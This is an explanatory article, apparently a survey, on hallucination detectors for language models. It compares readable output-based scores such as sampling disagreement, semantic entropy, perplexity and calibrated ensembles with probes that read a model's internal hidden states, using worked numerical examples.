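# Readable reliability scores and internal hallucination detectors for language models

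## What a hallucination detector measures and what it can see

A large language model writes text one fragment at a time, choosing each fragment according to its estimated probability given everything before it. This procedure does not check the text against the world, and models regularly produce fluent but wrong statements, which researchers call hallucinations. A hallucination detector estimates the risk of hallucination in an answer, a sentence or a single claim, so that a person or another program can decide whether to rely on it.

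Detectors fall into two families. One computes a score from the model's output, such as how much repeated answers to the same question disagree, or how well a supplied document supports the text. An outsider with the same records can usually follow how the score was computed. The other family uses the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing each word, and usually analyzes them with a small trained classifier called a probe. Activations may contain information that doesn't appear in the text, but a probe's output is harder to explain. Comparing the families requires establishing what counts as an error, which data each detector uses and what its score means, and the literature is inconsistent on all three.

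### False, unsupported, or both

The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) defines hallucination as generated content that is factually incorrect or not grounded in the provided context. This definition combines two separate tests, factuality and faithfulness. A claim is factual if it agrees with facts about the world. It is faithful if the source given to the model supports it, whether or not the claim is true.

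A detail in a news summary can be factual without being faithful to the article. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, ran several models on a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. One model's summary placed the election in 2016, which was the right year but did not appear in the article. The same summary renamed the candidate "Zac Goldwin", which is neither factual nor faithful. A detector that compares the summary with the article should flag the year, but a detector of falsehoods should not.

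How often unsupported content turns out to be true depends on the system. Annotators for Maynez and colleagues (2020) found hallucinations in more than 70% of single-sentence summaries, and over 90% of the material that models had added from outside the article was wrong. *Hallucinated but Factual!* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) found that much of the hallucinated content agreed with world knowledge, and some of it gave readers useful background. The 2020 study also found that models with general pretraining had the largest share of true additions, so checking whether the article supports a claim and checking whether the claim is true may well give different results more often as models learn more.

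Papers use the terms for this distinction inconsistently. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces "hallucination" from machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence, to summarisation, where "intrinsic" came to mean contradicting the source and "extrinsic" adding something the source cannot confirm. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, use "intrinsic" for anything the supplied context does not support and "extrinsic" for anything unsupported by what the model should have learned in training. The year 2016 in the Goldsmith summary is extrinsic in the older usage and intrinsic in the newer one. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, even count some true answers as hallucinations because nothing in the training data supports them. Testing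 a detector against that definition would probably require the full training set.

*The Map of Misbelief* (2025) objects to the distinction between faithfulness and factuality, arguing that it confuses the source of an error with the standard for judging it. The objection is fair as a point about causes, since a model can write a falsehood because it ignored the document or because it never learned the fact. But the standard matters more for testing a detector, because it determines which answers are labeled wrong, and measured accuracy changes with the standard a benchmark uses.

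A source supports a claim if it backs the claim, and a model uses a source if the source caused it to write the claim. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that is asked for the capital of Germany, answers "Berlin" from memory, and then cites a document that happens to agree. The document supports the answer, but the model didn't use it. Wallat and colleagues reserve the word "faithfulness" for citations where the source both supports the claim and was used to write it, which is a narrower sense than the one summarisation researchers established.

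### Where detectors tap the model

A model produces every word by the same loop. Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an operation called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into the vector of the current one, and further arithmetic transforms the result. The vector that a model holds for a token at one of its layers is a hidden state. From the last hidden state the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw weighted by probability, appends it to the text and starts again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

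P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_L | x, y₁, …, y_L₋₁)

where x is the prompt and y₁ to y_L are the tokens of the answer.

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that runs 16 detectors over 17 datasets, sorts detectors by how much of this loop they need. Black-box detectors use only the input and output text, so they work with any service that returns text. Some prompt the model to state its confidence. Others collect several answers to the same question and measure how much they disagree. SelfCheckGPT, for example, tests whether the extra answers support or contradict the first.

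Gray-box detectors also use the probabilities the model gives to its output tokens. Suppose an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The probability of the whole sequence is 0.36, and a common risk score is one minus that, or 0.64. The geometric mean of the three, which corrects for the length of the answer, is 0.71. The lowest single probability is 0.5. Published detectors use all of these measures, which can rank a set of answers differently. A reader who sees only the word "Berlin" cannot tell whether the model gave it a probability of 0.99 or 0.4. Sampling the model repeatedly and counting how often the same answer returns can give a rough estimate, but this requires many extra runs.

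White-box detectors need hidden states, attention patterns or gradients (measures of how the output would change if an internal value changed). In practice, only someone who has the model's weights or runs the model can get these, so for most commercial services only the operator can use a white-box detector.

Many papers draw the boundaries differently. *UQLM* (2025), a Python package for scoring answers, classes token-probability methods as "white-box", and so does its companion paper, *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (2025). In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) use "white-box" for both token probabilities and hidden states, as do Agnimo and colleagues. A claim that white-box methods beat some alternative may therefore rest on token probabilities alone, without using the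 model's internals. The only way to tell is to check which inputs each method takes.

Gray-box access is also less dependable than it used to be. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), an archived guide, describes an interface that returns the log probability of each output token and of a few likely alternatives. More recent posts on OpenAI's developer forum report gaps. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* a user wrote that no OpenAI reasoning model had offered the feature. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* users reported that requests failed on GPT-5.2 and that the GPT-5.4 series returned probabilities for the chosen token but not the alternatives. On Google's forum, a developer reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no log probabilities, although Gemini 2.5 Flash had. These are users' reports, not official statements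 from either company, but anyone planning a gray-box detector for a hosted model should test the interface first.

### What makes a score readable

Detectors from both families usually produce a single numerical score that expresses the risk of error. The score is readable only if the reader knows its unit, its range, how it relates to actual error rates, and how to recompute it.

A score's unit is what it counts and the stretch of text it covers. "Four of the ten sampled answers contradict this one" has a unit anyone can understand. Some white-box detectors instead use the Mahalanobis distance to measure how far a hidden state lies from the centre of a reference set, which has a precise formula but no everyday meaning. The stretch of text also matters, because a score for a whole answer does not necessarily apply to one claim inside it. Vashurin and colleagues point out that sampling methods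 fail for individual claims, since a second long answer may never mention the claim in question.

It is easy to give a score a known range, but readers can easily over-interpret it. The scorers in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) all run from 0 to 1 by construction, with no calibration step. The geometric mean of 0.71 in the example above also falls in that range, but we can't infer from it how many such answers are correct. That inference requires calibration, which means that about 70% of answers with a stated confidence of 0.7 are correct.

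A score can be recomputed if a second person can get the same figure from the recorded prompt, the outputs and, where necessary, the token probabilities. Missing records can sometimes be recovered. Agnimo and colleagues worked with a published set of human-annotated answers that lacked token probabilities, so they fed each answer back through the model that generated it and recorded the probability of each token. They could do this because the weights were public. Whether outsiders can check a score depends largely on that kind of access.

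Whether raw scores can become trustworthy confidence figures is a question Vashurin and colleagues put to an experiment. Raw scores, they observe, rank outputs well enough but can confuse the end user. They compared four ways of converting a raw score into a confidence between 0 and 1, each fitted on a calibration set of outputs held out from the test:

- Linear scaling stretches the observed range of scores to fit between 0 and 1.
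- Quantile scaling reports a rank. A confidence of 0.9 means that only a tenth of the calibration outputs had uncertainty as low or lower.
- Binning groups calibration outputs with similar scores and reports the average quality of the group that a new output falls into.
- Isotonic regression fits a curve from uncertainty to expected quality, with the constraint that more uncertainty can never mean higher confidence.

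The test was the mean squared error between the confidence and the output's quality, as scored by AlignScore, a trained model that compares an answer with a reference. Binning and isotonic regression clearly beat both simple rescalings for almost every uncertainty method. Binning can make the ranking worse by changing the order of answers. Isotonic regression keeps the order and is the benchmark's recommended method.

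So calibration can give a score a meaning without weakening its power to rank, provided someone has labelled data to fit it on. In this experiment, a confidence of 0.8 predicts an AlignScore of about 0.8, not an 80% chance of being true, and the calibration data came from the same datasets as the test data. The method needs only pairs of scores and quality ratings, so it should work on a probe's output as well as on a disagreement count. Calibration alone therefore gives no reason to prefer readable scores to internal detectors, and any advantage of readable scores has to come from the unit and from recomputation.

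### Ranking, thresholds and false alarms

Most papers evaluate detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a detector scores a random wrong answer as riskier than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. For example, suppose two wrong answers have risk scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers have 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one, and the wrong answer has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is about 0.83.

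AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure calibration. A detector that gives every wrong answer a risk score of 0.02 and every right answer 0.01 has an AUROC of 1, even though its scores are useless as probabilities. Conversely, if 5% of the answers in a dataset are wrong, a detector that gives every answer a 5% risk is perfectly calibrated overall but has an AUROC of 0.5.

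AUROC also needs a yes-or-no label for each answer. In OpenHalDet, another language model, GPT-4o-mini, assigns that label, and Li and colleagues drop the cases where the tested model declined to answer. When quality is a matter of degree, researchers must choose a cut-off, and Vashurin and colleagues complain that this choice has been so arbitrary that results from different papers can't be compared. They prefer the prediction rejection ratio, which is calculated by discarding the most uncertain outputs first and tracking the average quality of the rest. The ratio is 1 when the detector ranks outputs as well as perfect knowledge of their quality would, and 0 when it does no better than discarding outputs at random.

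Anyone deploying a detector has to pick a threshold, the score above which an answer gets flagged. Lowering it catches more errors but also flags more good answers. AUROC summarises performance over all possible thresholds, including many that nobody would choose, and doesn't account for how common errors are. When errors are rare, most flags can fall on good answers. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and a detector catches 80% of the errors and falsely flags 10% of the good answers. It flags 40 wrong answers and 95 right ones, so only about 30% of its flags are correct.

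Whether 30% is good enough depends on what a flag sets off. A reviewer who reads 135 answers and finds 40 errors has spent the time well, and the 865 unflagged answers now contain only 10 errors, or 1.2%. Software that deletes every flagged answer would throw away more than two good ones for each bad one. The same detector looks very different as the share of errors changes:

| Share wrong | Correct flags per 1,000 | False flags per 1,000 | Flags that are correct |
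|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 10 | 99 | 9% |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 16.7% | 134 | 83 | 62% |
| 58.6% | 469 | 41 | 92% |

The two highest rates come from Vashurin and colleagues, who had models write short biographies. The share of unsupported claims ranged from 16.7% for one model in English to 58.6% for another in Russian. The lowest rate comes from a study of a different failure. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) measured how often models answered from memory instead of using the documents they were given, and found rates between 1.2% and 15.7% of testable claims, depending on the model. Their best type of signal reached an average AUROC of 0.79, which is respectable in this field. But acting on it brought no improvement at such low rates, and they concluded that the detector was not yet accurate enough to use.

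## The case for readable scores computed from the output

Customers of a hosted language model usually get only its text and, in some cases, its token probabilities. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, Dylan Bouchard and Mohit Singh Chauhan of the US health company CVS Health argue for detectors that work with only this information. Human reviewers can't read everything a large deployment produces, and checking a random sample is unlikely to be enough where errors are dangerous. A score computed when the model answers lets the organisation block doubtful answers or send them to a reviewer first.

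The scores in this section need no reference document, answer key or internet connection. They measure uncertainty and treat it as a warning of error, on the assumption that a model usually repeats a fact it has learned but gives different answers when it is guessing. This assumption can fail, because a model can also repeat a mistake. But the scores are based on measurements that anyone can follow, such as "three of the five answers agreed".

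### Asking the same question again

Potsawee Manakul, Adian Liusie and Mark Gales introduced SelfCheckGPT in 2023, and it is still the standard example of a detector that needs only text. It works in four steps:

1. The model answers a prompt, and the detector splits the answer into sentences.
2. The model answers the same prompt again, typically 10 to 20 times, with enough randomness in the choice of tokens for the answers to differ.
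3. An entailment model compares each original sentence with each new answer and estimates the probability that the two contradict each other.
4. The detector averages these probabilities for each sentence.

For a sentence r and N new answers, the risk score is

risk(r) = (1/N) × [P(answer 1 contradicts r) + … + P(answer N contradicts r)]

Suppose a model writes a biography containing the sentence "She was born in Leeds", and five new biographies from the same model contradict it with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.3. The sentence gets a risk of 0.6, the average of the five. To see why, a reviewer can read where the new biographies say she was born.

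Step 3 has several variants. Some count shared word sequences, some compare vectors that represent the words' meanings, and some test the new answers with multiple-choice questions drawn from the original. Papers often report results for "SelfCheckGPT" without naming the variant, which makes the results harder to interpret.

Manakul and colleagues tested SelfCheckGPT on biographies written by a language model. *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* (Wilson and Akrout, 2026) reuses this dataset of 238 biographies and 1,908 sentences. Human annotators marked each sentence as accurate, slightly inaccurate or badly inaccurate. About 73% had some inaccuracy, so random flags are right about 73% of the time. Detectors are usually compared by the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages the share of correct flags as the threshold loosens.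 SelfCheckGPT scored 82 at finding inaccurate sentences, compared with 73 for random flagging, and 44 at finding accurate ones, compared with 27. Wilson and Akrout don't say which variant of SelfCheckGPT produced these scores, so the scores may not be the method's best. They still show that disagreement between samples helps predict accuracy, which was the main result of the 2023 work.

### Counting meanings instead of wordings

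A detector that compares strings would count "The bridge opened in 1912" and "It was in 1912 that the bridge opened" as a disagreement, even though they mean the same thing. Semantic entropy avoids this by grouping answers by meaning before measuring how spread out they are. Sebastian Farquhar, Jannik Kossen, Lorenz Kuhn and Yarin Gal described it in *Nature* in 2024.

The procedure starts with several sampled answers to one question. An entailment model then checks each pair in both directions, and two answers join the same group only if each follows from the other. The two-way test keeps vaguer answers apart from more specific ones. "It opened in 1912" follows from "It opened in April 1912", but the reverse doesn't hold, so these two answers go into different groups. The last step computes the entropy of the groups:

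H = −Σ p(C) log₂ p(C)

Here the sum runs over the groups, and p(C) is the share of answers in group C. Take five answers to the question about the bridge. Three give 1912 in different words, one gives 1913 and one gives 1908. The shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so

H = −(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2) ≈ 0.44 + 0.46 + 0.46 ≈ 1.37 bits

The entropy of five answers ranges from 0, when they all agree, to log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, when they all differ. It is 0 even if they all agree on the wrong year. A bit is the uncertainty of one fair coin toss. Raising 2 to the power of 1.37 gives about 2.6, so the model's uncertainty was about that of a choice among 2.6 equally likely answers.

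This version only counts answers, so it works on text alone. With token probabilities, a detector can weight each answer by the probability the model assigned it. Suppose the three wordings of "1912" had probabilities of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05, "1913" had 0.04 and "1908" had 0.01. Adding the probabilities within each group and dividing by the total gives shares of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. The entropy falls to 0.54 bits because the two odd years were unlikely draws. Counting gives a noisier estimate of the same spread, and a coarse one, since five samples can produce only seven different entropy values.

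In the *Nature* paper's main result, semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers better than entropy computed on exact wordings, and better than asking the model whether its answer was true. The comparison with exact wordings is the evidence for grouping answers by meaning, because the two methods differ in little else.

Semantic entropy describes the question rather than any particular answer to it. If the system had shown the user "1908", the entropy would still be 1.37 bits, although four of the five samples disagree with that answer. SelfCheckGPT would give "1908" a much higher risk than "1912". Semantic entropy also suits short answers better than long ones. Two biographies that share nineteen facts and differ on the twentieth don't entail each other, so they go into separate groups, and the entropy of a set of biographies will usually be near its maximum. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty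 Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* argues that most existing uncertainty methods were designed for short outputs and carry over poorly to long ones. As a remedy, it studies breaking a long answer into claims or sentences, scoring each one, and combining the results only if someone needs a figure for the whole.

### Perplexity and stated confidence

Both methods above require extra answers. Perplexity uses only the token probabilities of the answer that the model has already written:

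perplexity = exp(−(1/L) × [ln p₁ + … + ln p_L])

where L is the number of tokens and p₁ to p_L are their probabilities. For the three-token answer with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, perplexity is 1.41. This is one divided by 0.71, the geometric mean of the same probabilities, so the two scores always rank answers in opposite order. A perplexity of 1.41 means that the model was, on average, about as unsure of each token as if it were choosing among 1.41 equally likely ones. The lowest possible value is 1, and there is no highest.

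Perplexity is easy to explain and recompute, but it measures how predictable the wording was. A correct answer in unusual words can score worse than a common misconception in familiar ones. *HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) provides some evidence that this matters. It used perplexity as a baseline on two datasets of annotated answers and reports AUROCs of only 0.46 and 0.63. The test put perplexity at a disadvantage, though, because the scores came from running existing answers through Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, and other models had written much of that text. The probabilities therefore reflected how predictable each answer was to Llama, which may differ from how uncertain the original model's predictions were.

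Stated confidence is the simplest score to obtain. A user can ask the model to add a percentage to its answer, and divide by 100. Another approach is to send the question and the answer back in a fresh request and ask whether the answer is correct. Bouchard and Chauhan use a version that Jiuhai Chen and Jonas Mueller proposed in 2023, which allows three replies:

score = 0 for "incorrect", 0.5 for "not sure", 1 for "correct"

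The fresh request leaves out the earlier conversation, and a different model can act as the judge.

Stated confidence, such as "I am 90% sure", is easy to understand, but a reader can't recompute it from the record. The model generates the figure token by token, like the rest of its text, rather than calculating it from a count or formula. A reader can only ask again and see whether the reply is the same. Like any raw score, a stated 90% also needs calibration before anyone can take it at face value.

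### A common scale from 0 to 1

These signals come in different units, and some run upwards with risk while others run downwards. Bouchard and Chauhan convert them all into confidence scores between 0 and 1, where higher means more confident. For semantic entropy, they divide by the maximum and subtract the result from one:

confidence = 1 − H / log₂(m + 1)

where m is the number of extra answers. The bridge example has one original answer and four extra ones, so its confidence is 1 − 1.37/2.32, or 0.41. They use the counting version of semantic entropy because the probability version, in the form they consider, has no upper limit and can't be rescaled this way.

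The resulting scores share a range, but a value of 0.5 means something different for each of them:

| Score | Extra answers needed? | What a value of 0.5 means |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match rate | Yes | Half of the extra answers are identical to the first |
| Non-contradiction probability | Yes | On average, an extra answer is as likely as not to contradict the first |
| Rescaled semantic entropy | Yes | The answers are half as spread out as they could be |
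| Rescaled cosine similarity | Yes | The vectors for the answers' meanings show no similarity on average |
| Geometric mean of token probabilities | No | The average token, in the geometric sense, had a probability of 0.5 |
| Lowest token probability | No | The least likely token had a probability of 0.5 |
| Judgement by a model | No | The judging model replied that it was not sure |

A dashboard that shows 0.5 without naming the score would therefore be nearly useless. Cosine similarity is the worst case because it runs from −1 to 1. Rescaling it to run from 0 to 1 turns "no similarity" into 0.5, which looks like moderate confidence.

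Once the scores share a range, they can be combined. The suite's ensemble is a weighted average:

ensemble = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K

The weights are non-negative and add up to one. Suppose an answer has a rescaled entropy of 0.41, a geometric mean of 0.71 and a judge's score of 1, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The ensemble gives 0.205 + 0.213 + 0.2, or about 0.62. A reader can see from the three terms that disagreement between the samples lowered the total and that the judge gave the answer full marks. The suite tunes the weights to maximise AUROC, or another measure of accuracy, on answers that someone has already graded. The ensemble is still readable, but it needs labelled data, unlike the scores it combines.

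An early version of the paper tested the suite on answers from GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, with 1,000 questions from each of six benchmarks and 15 extra answers per question. On NQ-Open, a set of short factual questions, Gemini got 28% right. Of the answers with a confidence above 0.6 on the best sampling score, 63% were right. On SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, keeping only answers that scored above the same threshold on a token-probability score raised accuracy from 70% to 85%. These gains are useful, but they also show how misleading an uncalibrated score can be. On NQ-Open, 37% of the answers that passed the filter were wrong, which would be unacceptable in most of the settings the suite is meant for.

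Using a model as the judge worked worst. On SVAMP its best AUROC was 0.51, about the same as guessing, while rescaled semantic entropy reached 0.88. Both models tested are now several generations old, and Bouchard and Chauhan caution that newer models may be better judges, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. No sampling score or token-probability score was best in every test. The lowest token probability did well on NQ-Open but poorly on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

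The evidence for the ensemble is mixed in this early version, which compares methods by F1, a measure that balances the share of accepted answers that are right against the share of right answers that the filter accepts. On Gemini's answers, the ensemble beat the best individual score on GSM8K by 0.62 to 0.58, tied on two other benchmarks and fell slightly behind on three. A workshop version of *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* widened the test to four models. There the ensemble beat the best individual score in 18 of 24 comparisons by AUROC and in 16 of 24 by F1. The final paper, which Bouchard and Chauhan published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, concludes that the tuned ensemble typically surpasses its components. The workshop results are consistent with that conclusion, but a practitioner who has graded answers for tuning the ensemble could instead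 use them to pick the best individual score.

Among the single scores, those based on an entailment model were strong throughout. According to the workshop version, they lose their power when a model's sampled answers to the same question hardly vary. Sampling scores work by measuring that variation.

### Detectors that learn patterns in the output

Readable scores discard much of the information in the token probabilities. Perplexity averages over all tokens, so high uncertainty at a date can look the same as mild uncertainty spread over a paragraph. HALT preserves the order of the tokens by treating the log probabilities of each chosen token and 19 alternatives as a time series. It adds five computed features per token, such as the chosen token's rank among the alternatives and the change in uncertainty since the previous token. A small neural network with about 5 million parameters processes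 the series forwards and backwards, focuses on the 15% of positions with the strongest internal response, and outputs a probability of hallucination.

Shapiro and colleagues trained this network on about 60,000 labelled answers and tested it on ten groups of tasks, from summarisation to mathematics. They measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 for hallucinated answers and the F1 for sound ones. HALT scored 0.67, compared with 0.43 for the best classifier that received only summary statistics of the same probabilities and 0.34 for perplexity with a fixed threshold. They conclude that averaging discards a lot of information.

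That conclusion is probably right, but the evidence for it is weaker than the gap suggests. Guessing at random in proportion to the labels would have scored 0.51, so the summary statistics did worse than chance. This is probably because the test applied a single threshold to all ten groups, which made some baselines give nearly every answer the same label. The gap is smaller when measured by AUROC, which avoids this problem. On RAGTruth, a dataset of answers based on supplied documents, HALT reached 0.71 and perplexity 0.63.

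HALT works best when it has the probabilities of the alternative tokens as well as the chosen one. With only the chosen token's probability, its macro-F1 fell from 0.67 to 0.59. This matters to anyone using a hosted model that returns only that probability, as users have reported of recent OpenAI models.

A further test used answers that Llama 3.1-8B had generated itself. It covered CoQA, which consists of conversational questions about a passage, SQuAD, which has questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and XSum, which asks for one-sentence news summaries. Shapiro and colleagues took the figures for the two sampling methods from another group's paper. All figures are AUROCs:

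| Detector | CoQA | SQuAD | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT with an entailment model | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| HALT | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.59 |

HALT is far ahead on SQuAD and far behind on CoQA, so the table doesn't support a general ranking. Semantic entropy does slightly worse than guessing on XSum. This may be the problem with longer texts again, since two accurate summaries of the same article don't always entail each other.

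HALT is better evidence that the output contains useful information than that a readable score can capture it. Its score lies between 0 and 1, but nobody can say what separates a 0.6 from a 0.7. Like a probe, it is a trained classifier, but it takes token probabilities as input. It also has to be trained separately for each language model.

Wilson and Akrout try to learn from text alone, with a single answer and no token probabilities. Their detector passes the answer through an embedding model, a separate model that turns each token into a vector. An answer becomes a path through a space of many dimensions, and the authors' hypothesis is that true and false answers move through this space differently. They fit two matrices to labelled examples. One predicts the next vector in accurate text and the other predicts the next vector in hallucinated text. For a new answer, the detector runs both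 and compares their errors:

ΔE = √(Σ e_h²) − √(Σ e_c²)

where e_h is the error of the hallucination matrix at each step and e_c is the error of the accurate one. If the hallucination matrix predicts the path better, ΔE is negative, and the detector flags the answer when ΔE falls below a chosen threshold.

The results depend heavily on the dataset. On summaries from HaluEval, a benchmark that pairs correct with hallucinated answers, balanced accuracy ranged from 80% to 99%, depending on the embedding model. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on true and false answers, so guessing scores about 50%. It was 64% to 68% on FELM, which covers mathematics, science and other domains, and 65% to 69% on the biographies from the SelfCheckGPT study. If the method detected falsehood in general, its accuracy should not vary this much. A simpler explanation for the 99% is that HaluEval's false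 summaries have a recognisable style.

On the biographies, the detector scored 85 for inaccurate sentences with its best embedding model, against the SelfCheckGPT figure of 82, and 42 for accurate ones, against 44. The test set had only 32 biographies, because the other 206 were used to fit the matrices. Each reported F1 and balanced accuracy also uses the threshold that maximises it, so those results are optimistic. The method is appealing because it needs so little at the time of use. But ΔE is a difference between two distances in an embedding space, and a reader can only compare it with the threshold.

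### What a single number leaves out

Even a perfectly readable score can leave its reader unsure what to do next, because a confidence of 0.41 doesn't identify which part of an answer is doubtful or what is wrong with it. In *Zero-source LLM Hallucination Detection with Human-like Criteria Probing*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that the labels and scalar scores of most existing detectors are poor tools for diagnosis for this reason. Human experts, they say, judge an answer on several criteria and weigh these according to the case.

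They also point out that sampling doesn't work when the model is unknown. A news agency or a social media platform may have to judge a text without knowing which model wrote it. It can't ask that model again and has no token probabilities, only the question and the answer.

Their remedy is a language model trained to break its verdict into parts. For each question and answer, the model draws up specific criteria under five general headings: factual, logical, semantic, temporal and social. It gives each criterion a weight and a score from 1 to 10, and the overall score is the weighted sum:

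s = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_m s_m

where the weights add up to one. The system repeats the whole assessment several times and averages the results. To train the model, Yang and colleagues used questions with known answers and generated a range of good and bad replies. A similarity measure compared each reply with the known answer and turned the result into a target score from 1 to 10. The model earned a higher reward the closer its own score came to the target. Nobody had to label hallucinations by hand, although the method does rely on existing answer keys. The authors report that it consistently outperforms earlier detectors.

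In one example, a model scored the answer "Norway" to the question of which country hosted the 1948 Winter Olympics. It gave factual grounding a weight of 60%, and temporal consistency and semantic precision 20% each. It commented that the games took place in St. Moritz, Switzerland, that the answer raises no temporal issue, and that the answer is vague and misleading. The overall score was 1 out of 10. This is much more useful to a reviewer than a bare 0.1, because the reviewer can see what the error is and look up the suggested correction.

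The same example also shows the remedy's limits. A weighted sum can equal 1 only if every criterion scores 1, including temporal consistency, where the model found no problem. If that criterion had scored 10 and the others 1, the total would have been 2.8. The example omits the scores for the separate criteria, so a reader can't tell how the total was reached. A language model also generated the explanation. If the model had gotten the host country wrong, it could have generated an equally confident comment supporting a wrong verdict.

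Defenders of sampling scores can partly answer the objection by showing the sampled answers that the score summarizes. The 0.41 in the bridge example is based on five answers, three with 1912, one with 1913 and one with 1908. A reviewer who sees them knows that the year is the doubtful part and which alternatives to check. For short answers, showing the groups next to the score would provide much of the missing diagnosis without any further sampling. It would not explain why the answers varied, or help when the model gives the same answer every time.

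## The case for detectors that read the model's internal states

Scores based on disagreement among a model's sampled answers miss errors that the model repeats every time. Supporters of white-box detectors argue that the hidden states behind such an error may still differ from those behind a correct answer. A model with 8 billion parameters typically holds about 4,000 numbers per token at each of about 30 layers, but a reader of its text sees only the token it outputs.

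Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) hypothesize in *DRIFT* that intermediate layers hold signals of confidence that the final layer loses. Kamat, Blake and Werness (2026) add in *Grad Detect* that output scores only show the consequence of a hallucination and miss the internal process that led to it. Reading hidden states is also practical, because the model computes them anyway and a detector can read them during a single generation, with no extra answers. Bhatnagar and colleagues say that their probe adds less than 0.1% to the computation and can raise a warning before the answer appears.

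### Building a linear probe

The most common white-box detector is the linear probe. Building one takes five steps:

1. Collect answers from the model, or have it read statements that someone else wrote.
2. Label each one as right or wrong, using an answer key, human reviewers or another language model.
3. Store the model's hidden state for each answer at one chosen layer and one chosen token.
4. Fit a weight for every number in the hidden state, plus a constant, so that the weighted sum is high for wrong answers and low for right ones.
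5. For a new answer, compute the same weighted sum and convert it to a probability.

The formula is

p = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

where h₁ to h_d are the numbers in the hidden state, w₁ to w_d are the weights and b is the constant. Take a hidden state of only three numbers, 0.8, −1.2 and 0.5, with weights of 1.5, −0.5 and −2.0 and a constant of −0.3. The sum is 1.2 + 0.6 − 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.5, and σ(0.5) is about 0.62. Before calibration, the probe gives the answer a 62% risk of being wrong.

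A linear probe has thousands of weights but is often trained on only a few thousand labelled answers, so it can learn chance patterns in the training data. The usual remedy is to penalize large weights. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) raised a linear probe's average AUROC from 0.928 to 0.952 this way in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*.

The best layer to read varies between models. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, Lee and colleagues found that the best layer was 14 in Llama-3.1-8B, 16 in Mistral-7B and 18 in Qwen2.5-7B. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, found it closer to the end, typically at layer 25 of 36 in Qwen3-8B and layer 57 of 64 in Qwen3-32B. Builders therefore usually try many layers on held-out answers. A poor choice lowers the score only modestly. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, the last layer scored 0.918, the middle one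 0.941 and the best one 0.952. Averaging the probes from the five most promising layers gave 0.954, so builders don't have to rely on a single layer.

The choice of token determines what information the probe can use. At the last token of the question, the probe gives an estimate before the model has written anything, while at the end of the answer it can also use the answer. In long text, a probe can score every token, and the builder then needs a rule for combining token scores into a score for a name, a sentence or the whole answer.

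Taking the maximum token score works well when an error is confined to a few tokens. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final "02" is wrong. If the tokens score 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the average is only 0.33, but the maximum is 0.9. But longer answers are more likely to trigger false alarms. If each token in a correct answer had an independent 0.1% chance of a high score, 39% of correct 500-token answers would contain at least one high score.

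In *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) measure how widely each token's hidden states spread across layers, add the entropy of the next-token probabilities, and feed the full sequence of measurements to a small network. In one of their examples, the false sentence "Praia is a city in Portugal, not a country", the spread jumps at "Portugal". A probe that reads only the last token, or an average over tokens, could miss the jump.

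### From single statements to names in long text

*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) introduced the detector that later papers call SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction based on Language Model Activations). Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier to tell true statements from false ones using a model's hidden states as it read or generated them. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes the set-up. The classifier was a small neural network with three layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, so it could combine the hidden-state values in more complicated ways than a weighted sum. Azaria and Mitchell tried hidden states from five layers in each of two open models, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b. They trained the classifier on statements about five topics and tested it on a sixth, so that it couldn't succeed by memorising facts about the test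 topic.

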